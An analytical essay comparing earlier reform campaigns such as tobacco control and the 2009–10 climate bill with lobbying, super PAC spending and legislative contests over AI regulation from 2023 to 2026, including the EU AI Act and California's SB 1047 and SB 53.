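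Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to an opposing committee, and could have given far more. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook withdrew its support for the committee the next month.

California law let Mactaggart withdraw the initiative until 28 June, and he offered to do so if the legislature passed an acceptable law. The companies disliked the legislature's bill, but less than the initiative, which would have let consumers sue over any violation and required a 70 per cent majority in the legislature to amend. The bill allowed private lawsuits only over data breaches, and an ordinary majority could change it later. Both houses passed it unanimously on the last possible day, reusing the number of a bill the companies had stopped the year before.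 Californians gained the right to see the data companies held on them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale.

In 2019 the companies sought a series of amendments. The legislature rejected or narrowed most of them but temporarily exempted data about employees. Mactaggart concluded that an ordinary statute was too easy to weaken and paid for a second initiative, which passed in 2020 with 56 per cent of the vote. It created an agency to enforce the law and allowed only amendments that further its purpose. Some civil-liberties groups opposed it because they thought it too weak. As a single funder, Mactaggart could decide quickly, but he could also accept terms that others in the movement would have refused.

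Companies asked Congress for one national privacy law instead of many state laws, as AI companies later did for AI. A House committee approved such a bill 53 to 2 in 2022. It would have overridden most of California's law, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, did not bring it to a vote of the full House. A second attempt failed in 2024. About 20 other states passed privacy laws, many based on a weaker model that Virginia adopted in 2021 and that business preferred. California's law is eight years old in 2026, too recent for the ten-year test. So far it has grown stronger, but the industry has limited its spread.

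### The climate bill of 2009 and 2010

The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions at 17 per cent below the 2005 level by 2020 and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Its supporters gave up in the Senate a year later, a few votes short. They were less obviously latecomers than the anti-smoking campaigners, since several large environmental groups had lobbied in Washington for decades and senators had introduced similar bills since 2003. But the coal, oil and electricity companies had lobbied there longer and employed people in far more places.

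In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) estimated each sector's spending on climate lobbying by multiplying its total lobbying spending by the share of its federal lobbying reports that mentioned terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade". In 2016 dollars, the total across sectors rose from $58 million in 2003–04 to $443 million in 2007–08 and $716 million in 2009–10, then fell to $154 million by 2015–16. Legislators introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–14 as in 2009–10, but spending was only a third as high because none of the later bills could pass. The industry's spending thus rose and fell with the threat of legislation, as models of counteractive lobbying predict.

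Transport, electricity and fossil-fuel companies and general business associations outspent environmental groups and renewable-energy firms by about ten to one. Brulle warns against treating each sector as a single side, because electricity companies that burned mainly gas tended to lobby for the bill, while those that burned coal lobbied against it. The spending gap between supporters and opponents must therefore have been smaller than ten to one, perhaps much smaller. Declared positions are also an unreliable guide to which side a company was on. Brulle cites Jacob Grumbach's argument that some companies joined a coalition in favour of climate legislation as a hedge while belonging to another that opposed it.

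The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode got around this problem by using share prices to identify each company's interest. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that people were betting on the bill in a prediction market at the time. The price of a bet that pays a dollar if the bill becomes law is roughly the market's estimate of its chances. Suppose that price rises from 50 to 55 cents while a coal company's shares fall 0.2 per cent more than expected from the rest of the market. If the five-point rise in the bill's chances caused that drop, a rise from no chance to certainty would lower the share price by 4 per cent. Other news also moves share prices, so the estimate needs many days of data.

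This method let Meng and Rode sort companies into expected winners and losers without relying on what the companies said. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reports that companies spent more on lobbying the more the bill was likely to change their value. Some of the biggest spenders, including General Electric, stood to gain. Expected winners and losers spent similar amounts, but Meng and Rode estimate that the losers' lobbying was more effective. Overall, lobbying reduced the bill's chances from 55 to 42 per cent, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*. Meng and Rode multiplied those 13 points by $467 billion, the estimated climate damage the law would have prevented, to get an expected cost of about $60 billion.

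There was only one bill, and it failed, so nobody could observe what would have happened to it with more or less lobbying. The 13-point estimate comes instead from a model of how companies compete to influence policy. The model assumes that a company lobbies until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, so its spending reflects how effective it expects its lobbying to be. If companies misjudged their effectiveness, the estimate is wrong. The estimate also covers only publicly traded companies and leaves out the environmental groups.

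*Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records*, an earlier paper by Meng, gives another reason for caution. It put the bill's cost to listed companies at $150 billion. Reducing the bill's chances by 13 points would have saved them about $20 billion in expectation, while all the climate lobbying of those two years cost around $700 million. Opponents who could get such a return should have spent much more. Olson's theory offers one explanation for why they didn't, since all of them shared the benefit. But lobbying may also have reduced the bill's chances by less than 13 points. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined federal energy bills in the previous Congress and found that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether they passed.

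Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves most of the failure unexplained. The bill had a 45 per cent chance of failing without any lobbying and a 58 per cent chance with it. Given that it failed, the chance that lobbying made the difference is about 13 in 58, or 22 per cent. Meng lists other commonly cited causes: the Democrats lost their 60th seat in the Senate, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was growing.

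Meng and Rode do not know why the losers lobbied more effectively. They suggest that these companies may have been better organised or better informed, or had more influence through other issues. The losers were also defending the status quo, which was a large advantage by itself in the 98 disputes.

Ten years later the United States still had no national limit on emissions. Obama had instead used the Clean Air Act to regulate power stations, and his successor began undoing the regulation. In 2022 Congress subsidised clean energy, which created few losers, but it cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

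### What separates the failure from the successes

| | Tobacco control | Consumer finance | California privacy | Climate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How late | Decades | New coalition of mostly older groups | New group, years behind the companies | Established groups, but younger than the energy lobby |
| Money | Industry ahead by 4 to 10 times in three Californian votes | Industry far ahead | One donor with over 3 million dollars; industry had far more in reserve | About 10 to 1 by sector, less by side |
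| Industry's head start | Strong in legislatures, weak in city councils | Strong, but damaged by the bank rescues | Strong in the legislature, weak with voters | Strong in the Senate |
| Event or new venue | City councils, ballots, courts | Financial crisis | Ballot initiative, data scandal | None that helped |
| Ten years later | Local laws had spread; federal warnings blocked | Bureau working, some rules gone; mostly idle by 2026 | After eight years, stronger | No national limit |

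The financial reform and the climate bill are the easiest pair to compare, because the same Congress considered both, under the same president and the same 60-vote rule. Obama signed the financial reform on 21 July 2010, and the Senate's leaders dropped the climate bill the next day. Both industries were rich and well connected, so money and contacts cannot explain the difference. The financial crisis probably explains at least part of it. Voters had lost jobs and homes in the crisis and blamed the banks, and few legislators wanted to face them having done nothing.

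A disaster is not always enough, though. In April 2010, while senators were negotiating the climate bill, an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The bill still failed, and the spill made a compromise harder because the negotiators had been offering more offshore drilling in exchange for votes. Preventing spills is also a different problem from limiting emissions, whereas the collapse of the mortgage market was a direct reason to create an agency that would regulate mortgages. The anti-smoking campaigners succeeded without a sudden crisis, but they needed decades.

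The change of venue helped in two of the three successes, but only certain venues worked. The anti-smoking campaigners failed twice when they moved from the legislature to a statewide vote, because advertising has a large influence on an election with 11 million voters. City councils suited them better. In 2018, the privacy campaigners used a ballot initiative as leverage without holding a vote. The companies were still defending the status quo, but they could no longer rely on legislative inaction to preserve it. Suppose the initiative rated 80 on a strictness scale from 0 to 100 and had a 60 per cent chance of passing. If the legislature did nothing, the companies could expect an average result of 48, compared with 0 a month earlier. A law rated 45 would then look acceptable.

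Supporters of the climate bill had a similar threat, that EPA could regulate emissions under the Clean Air Act if Congress did nothing. This threat was weaker because, as the companies knew, an agency needs years to write a rule and the next president can withdraw it. A popular vote in California would have bound companies within months and been very hard to reverse.

Business allies alone explain little about which challengers succeed. The climate bill failed despite support from General Electric and a group of large electricity companies, while smoking laws mostly passed against united business opposition. In the state debates that *Evidence and argument in policymaking* examined, tobacco representatives always opposed new clean-air laws, and so did 83 per cent of other business representatives. Tobacco companies organised some of this opposition themselves. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes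 how Philip Morris used trade associations to fight a Massachusetts rule on disclosing cigarette ingredients, so that the opposition would look broad and local. The federal tobacco act did pass with a business ally, but that ally was the market leader and got terms it could accept. Dodd–Frank's exemptions suggest an easier method, which is to exempt the businesses whose opposition would do the most damage.

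Public support was high at the outset of all three votes on smoking, but fell by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points once the industry advertised. De Bruycker and Colli found that public agreement strongly predicted success in European climate disputes, but in California, polls taken before a campaign predicted the vote poorly. An initiative that started with 60 per cent support would probably have lost to a campaign like those. Public opinion still moved towards the campaigners after defeat. In the industry's own surveys, the share of voters who thought other people's smoke harmful rose from 49 per cent in 1978 to 59 per cent in 1983. Glantz and Balbach partly credit the industry's advertising, which had made millions of people think about the question.

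All three successful groups had to keep fighting after they won, and the form of each victory affected how well it held. To undo the smoking laws, the tobacco companies had to either reverse hundreds of councils or win over state legislatures, and they won over many legislatures. The second privacy initiative is hard to amend because the text voters approved limits amendments, though a federal law could still override it. The consumer bureau had guaranteed funding and a director protected from removal, but both protections depended on judges and legislators, who changed. Creating the bureau also put the reformers' gains in one agency whose head a hostile president could appoint. Private groups can sue or criticise such an agency but can't do its work.

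None of these contests shows how the challengers would have fared had they started earlier, but the anti-smoking campaign provides the closest evidence. Minnesota passed a law on nonsmoking sections in 1975, which Glantz and Balbach say was the last such law to pass without vigorous opposition. The tobacco companies had identified the nonsmokers' movement as a problem by 1973 but fought its bills hard only after the Minnesota law. About two years later, they blocked the Californians' similar bill. The Californians might have met weaker opposition had they proposed it before 1975.

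## Money, staff and access of AI companies and AI safety groups

Cigarette companies had lobbied Congress for years before anyone organised against second-hand smoke. Some leading AI companies, however, were still new to Washington when AI safety groups arrived. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, first registered to lobby in 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). OpenAI started that year too. By early 2024, two AI safety groups, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had ten registered lobbyists between them. These groups were therefore at most slightly more than a year behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but many years behind Google, Microsoft and Meta.

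Hundreds of other organisations began lobbying on AI at about the same time. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI in 2025, about five times as many as in 2020, with the sharpest increase in 2023. Its analysis, published by Truthout as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, shows that many of these organisations were already lobbying on other subjects and had added AI. Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, for example, listed AI in the same item of a lobbying report as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter.

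### What each side reports spending

The newer AI companies took only a few years to reach the spending of much older lobbies.

| Company | July–September 2023 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $3.0 million | Usually more than $3 million |
| Apple | $1.8 million | $3.1 million |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | At least $2 million |
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 | $2.1 million |

The 2026 figures come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge. In the same quarter, OpenAI spent $1.5 million and the chip maker Nvidia spent $2.2 million, both company records. A late entrant with enough money can evidently match an established lobby's spending within three years. But spending did not give Anthropic control over how the government treated it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying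 Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Anthropic spent a record $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and in June the government halted the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

The safety groups were much smaller. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported spending $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, about a tenth of OpenAI's $2.99 million. Campaigners often describe that $310,000 as the spending of the largest AI safety advocacy nonprofit and compare it with more than $100 million from the AI industry, a ratio of over 300 to one.

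Filings show that 11 large technology companies spent about $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while one group that works only on AI spent $310,000. These figures are not directly comparable, because the companies' total covers everything they lobbied on, including tax, privacy and competition. The companies averaged $9.5 million each, 31 times what the group spent. If a tenth of their lobbying concerned rules for AI models, the average company would have outspent the group by three to one, and all 11 together by 34 to one. The filings do not show the true share. Brulle's method for climate lobbying, which counts only the share of reports that mention the subject, would give a better estimate, although it would still count in full a report that mentions AI alongside an unrelated subject such as the F-35.

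The comparison also leaves out other organisations that want AI regulated. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on algorithmic bias among many other subjects, reported $1.8 million in lobbying spending in 2025. Anthropic, which most tallies count as industry, supports stricter rules than its rivals do. The ratio of 300 to one compares a whole sector's lobbying on all subjects with one organisation's lobbying on a single subject. The industry does outspend the groups concerned with severe risks on lobbying, but probably by tens to one.

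Totals for a single company can vary between counts. OpenAI's lobbying spending in 2023 was $260,000 by one count and $380,000 by another. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the three companies' spending for July to September 2026 at $7.5 million, while their own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting rules, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying statute's. Double counting could be another cause, since a company's report already includes what it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income.

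### What the filings leave out

The interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024 suggest how much influence never reaches a lobbying report. After agenda-setting, the experts most often named these channels:

- advocacy (13 of the 17 interviews)
- academic capture, meaning influence over researchers, for instance through funding (10)
- control over what information reaches policymakers (9)
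- the social standing of people in the industry (7)
- influence over the media (7)

Advocacy is the only one of these channels that regularly produces a filing. The seventeen interviews cannot show which channel works best. They also took place before the industry had any large election committees, so the list describes the sector before it changed its methods.

Much direct contact also goes unreported. American law requires people to register as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who sees a few senators a year does not have to register. Infobae reports that in September 2026 leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House on a voluntary self-regulation scheme. Lobbying filings don't record the value of such access. Some safety groups also get meetings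 without spending much. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction, says it has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.

A company's lobbying registration date understates its head start if it hires a lobbyist who has already made contacts while working for other clients. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) quotes Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, who lobbies for OpenAI and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A safety group could also hire such a lobbyist if it had the money, though a firm that represents AI companies might turn it away.

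### Research money and the Center for AI Policy

The filings also leave out research funding, and safety groups receive substantial amounts of it. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. It also gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a training programme for researchers, and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. Each grant was at least 80 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying that year.

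The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, closed in 2025 for lack of money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that funders should move money from research to advocacy. Others have since argued the same, adding that companies can choose whether to adopt any advance in safety research until a law requires it.

Tax law partly explains why the money went to research. Gifts to an American charity are tax-deductible, but a charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. Under the rules for 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can deduct all but the first $25,000. The remaining $975,000 saves tax at 35 per cent, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. At the same cost to the donor, a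 lobbying group would receive only $658,750. Private foundations face extra paperwork when they fund such groups, and many avoid doing so.

Some people who broadly agreed with the argument disputed parts of it. Several charities campaign publicly on AI risk and are just as short of money, so tax status doesn't reliably show which organisations do advocacy. Coefficient Giving had also funded more policy work than its critics first counted, including grants to the research institute GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. Donors also struggle to tell good lobbying from bad because so much of it happens in private. The EPA records support both sides, since officials valued technical evidence but public-interest groups were seldom there to supply it.

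### Two election networks

In the 2026 midterm elections, both sides spent far more than they ever had on lobbying, using super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. It supports a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes how Public First, which supports tighter regulation, started some months later to oppose it. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats, another that backs Republicans, and an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

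The networks' announcements differ from their election filings. Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). Its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026 (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026), including $25.2 million since January, according to its own filing (Leading the Future, 2026). The committee had therefore raised about $50 million in 2025, and the remaining $75 million was either held by its affiliates or not yet received.

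| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on candidates that filings support | About $37 million | About $23 million, primaries only |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

The totals and the results come from a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* added up the filings of the group of that name and found $37.3 million across 50 races. NDTV Profit's larger figure for the group probably includes money that does not count as spending on federal candidates. By the end of March, the group's main committee had spent about $4.4 million on things other than transfers to its two arms. The network also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was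 running for governor of Florida, and its nonprofit had announced a $10 million advertising campaign.

Public First's $63 million is harder to confirm. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, had counted $18.9 million by 22 June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in most general elections, so most of the remaining $40 million probably went on things that filings do not record as support for a candidate. One of Public First's advertisements, for instance, praised a New Jersey congressman and asked viewers to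 ring and urge him to stand up for AI safeguards.

### Why the win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent. Neither rate measures influence, because each network chose whom to back. Suppose one network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 per cent chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it can expect about 41 of the 48 to win, or 85 per cent. Another network might back 17 candidates whose chances average 45 per cent and raise that average to 59 per cent. It could expect only about ten winners, but two or three of them would have lost without its support.

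Leading the Future's record looks much like the first case. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. Most of the network's candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED. Of these candidates, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Estimates of that spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million.

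Money may matter more in primaries, and in a safe seat the primary decides who goes to Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes Al Olszewski, a Montana Republican who lost his primary by 30 points after a committee in the Leading the Future network spent $877,000 to support his opponent. Olszewski blamed the money, but 30 points is a very large margin for advertising alone to produce, and the network had reasons to pick candidates who were already ahead. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that two of three Republicans it announced support for in one batch already had Trump's endorsement.

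A winning candidate may also disappoint the network that funded him. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent its $2 million supporting him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it supported most, called for federal guardrails. The advertisements gave such candidates no mandate from voters on AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement from the network's Democratic arm told Utah voters that McAdams had fought back against Trump's MAGA movement, while another AI-funded advertisement, in Texas, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) also found that the advertisements usually avoided mentioning AI.

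A network that backs a safe winner mostly gains access to that candidate. Its spending may also scare legislators into avoiding AI regulation because they don't want $8 million spent against them, an effect that win rates would not measure.

### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future tried to create that kind of fear in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, entered the race for Congress in October 2025. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary winner would almost certainly take the seat. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the network named him as its first target that November. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes an early advertisement warning that laws like his would create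 a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Later advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir.

The safety side responded slowly. By 19 February, the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was just entering the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The safety side then spent heavily, much of it near the end of the race. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the final amounts.

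| Who spent | For whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a crypto executive, Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and AI safety supporters | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

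On 23 June Bores lost to Lasher by 35 per cent to 39, with most votes counted. The safety side had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Bloomberg's money brought outside spending on Lasher's side to about $18 million, compared with $19 million for Bores. Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and from the governor, Kathy Hochul, for whom he had been director of policy. Late advertising has trouble overcoming such relationships in a local primary.

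Bores gained ground during the campaign. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and a 31 per cent chance on the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, some with him in front. The rise could have come from the advertisements for him, the press coverage that the attack brought him, or his own campaigning, and a single race is not enough to separate their effects.

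Lasher, who defeated the candidate the AI industry opposed, was not an ally of the industry. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres and said in his victory speech that he would take no instructions from either of the "two big AI companies" that had shown a strong interest in the seat.

Winning also hurt Leading the Future. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against spending like Leading the Future's, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again. The lobbying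 models predict that the established side will spend more once a challenger becomes a threat, but in New York the established side attacked first, which provoked the challengers.

If the aim was to keep legislators who wrote state AI laws out of Congress, it failed in California and Colorado, where Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel won seats with help from Public First. It is unknown how many other candidates decided to stay quiet about AI after watching the New York race.

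### The crypto model and a less friendly public

Leading the Future and Public First both borrowed their design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised a very large fund before the 2024 elections, supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents as a warning to the rest. It spent more than $40 million against its best-known target, Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee, and he lost. Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed. Public First copied Fairshake's separate Democratic and Republican arms but used them mostly to support candidates who favour regulation.

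The evidence for the method was weaker than its reputation suggests. Brown was a Democrat running in a strongly Republican state, so he might well have lost without Fairshake's opposition. In 2026, when Fairshake spent $166 million nationwide, Brown ran for the Senate again, campaigned on voters' unease about data centres, and won.

In addition, few voters cared about crypto, so a legislator who gave way to its lobby risked little. AI mattered much more to voters by the midterms. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

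These polls are encouraging for regulation in general but less clearly so for AI safety groups. The 56 per cent figure comes from a question about AI and data centres together, and a voter worried about electricity bills may have no view on testing requirements for new models. Brad Carson, who helps to lead Public First, has himself said that AI is not voters' first concern at the polls, according to Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026). The Democrats had a very good election for many reasons, so the success of candidates who criticised technology companies does not show that the criticism won them votes. Support for the smoking initiatives in California fell by 15 to 25 points once the industry began to advertise, so support for AI regulation may also fall during a fight over a specific bill.

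Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, answered critics by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Both can be right, because hostile voters may keep the industry from getting a law it wants, such as one that overrides state laws, without removing its advantage in blocking laws it opposes.

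### Whose money is behind the safety side

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. It did not mention this restriction when it announced the first gift, and many newspapers assumed the money would pay for campaigning. It disclosed the restriction only after reporters asked whether the gift complied with campaign finance law, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer suggested at the time that the group might be a "paper tiger" because its apparent strength rested on money it could not use in elections. Later spending in New York showed that the group had other donors, but the public does not know who most of them are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of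 his own money, and its employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that Anthropic provided half of Public First Action's $80 million. That share seems too high, because the group had reached $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. Anthropic's second gift would bring the total to about $100 million and its share to 40 per cent.

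The restricted money can still help election spending indirectly, because a nonprofit of this type must usually keep political activity below half of its spending. If all the money went through the nonprofit, it could spend just under $30 million on elections with only the $60 million from other donors. Anthropic's $40 million for public education would raise that limit to just under $50 million, all of which could come from the other donors.

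These developments can be read as advocacy catching up with industry. The people who run and fund Public First want rules that would bind every developer, including Anthropic. Anthropic says governments should require tests and independent evaluation, impose civil penalties, and be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A firm that cared only about profit would be unlikely to ask governments for the power to block its own products. The early patrons of the environmental movement also had their own views and connections, and the groups they funded later won laws that industry opposed.

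The contest can also be read as one part of the industry fighting another. NDTV Profit observes that both networks are largely backed by technology money and promote AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of using regulation to hinder its competitors, while the company says its concern about safety is genuine. A law requiring tests would add little cost for a developer that already tests its models carefully, but it might add a lot for a smaller rival. Some of Anthropic's other proposals, such as export controls on chips and measures against distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers, would protect its position more directly.

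Both readings can be true. Car makers joined environmental groups in asking for cleaner petrol because it suited them, and the air still improved. The safety groups would face a difficulty if they wanted a rule that Anthropic did not, such as a limit on how fast companies may develop more powerful models. A group that depends on Anthropic for 40 per cent of its income would have to risk losing that money to support the rule.

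Such funding also weakens a challenger's standing as an outsider. The anti-smoking campaigners in San Francisco were able to make the tobacco companies' money their main theme because they had almost none themselves. In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores for his support from rival super PACs.

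## Contests over AI laws since 2023

The European Union, California and New York had passed laws on advanced AI before Anthropic made its first large gift to the safety side in February 2026. Small groups with little money had pressed for those laws, and in California and New York they lost much of what they first asked for. From May 2025 many of the same groups were also trying, with more success, to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Defenders of existing policy also had the advantage in the 98 Washington disputes.

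### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft set duties based on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. That year, the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover these models. The subject became prominent only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models.

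The main attempt to remove those duties came in November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly over. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Two young European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued for lighter rules. Mistral was seven months old, and the Future of Life Institute had been lobbying on the act since before the company was founded. But Mistral was advised by Cédric O, France's digital minister until the year before, whose contacts gave it a head start despite its age.

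The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Codes of practice remained as a way to show compliance. This fits the usual European pattern, in which groups that want stricter rules do well once the Commission and Parliament both want a law.

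The sides switched roles in the next European contest. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the act. That November the Commission proposed delays as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package came into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

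Advocacy groups were now defending an existing law, but they could not prevent the delay. One reason is that the first of these duties were due to start in August 2026 and the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so leaving the law alone would also have brought a large change. The groups had also lost the Commission as an ally on this point. However, the Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models and added bans on using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The delay mostly hurt groups concerned with discrimination and consumer protection, while AI safety groups lost much less.

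### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audit law

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill on severe AI risks to pass a legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with the support of several advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth organisation Encode. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors.

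OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The amendments removed a proposed state regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, giving opponents the result they had failed to get in the legislature. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

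Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that advice closely. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill, opposition from other developers was milder than in 2024, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

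The most important provision lost between the two bills was the duty of care. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they handle risks but sets no minimum standard for how well they must do it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a sparse, general document. He thinks the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

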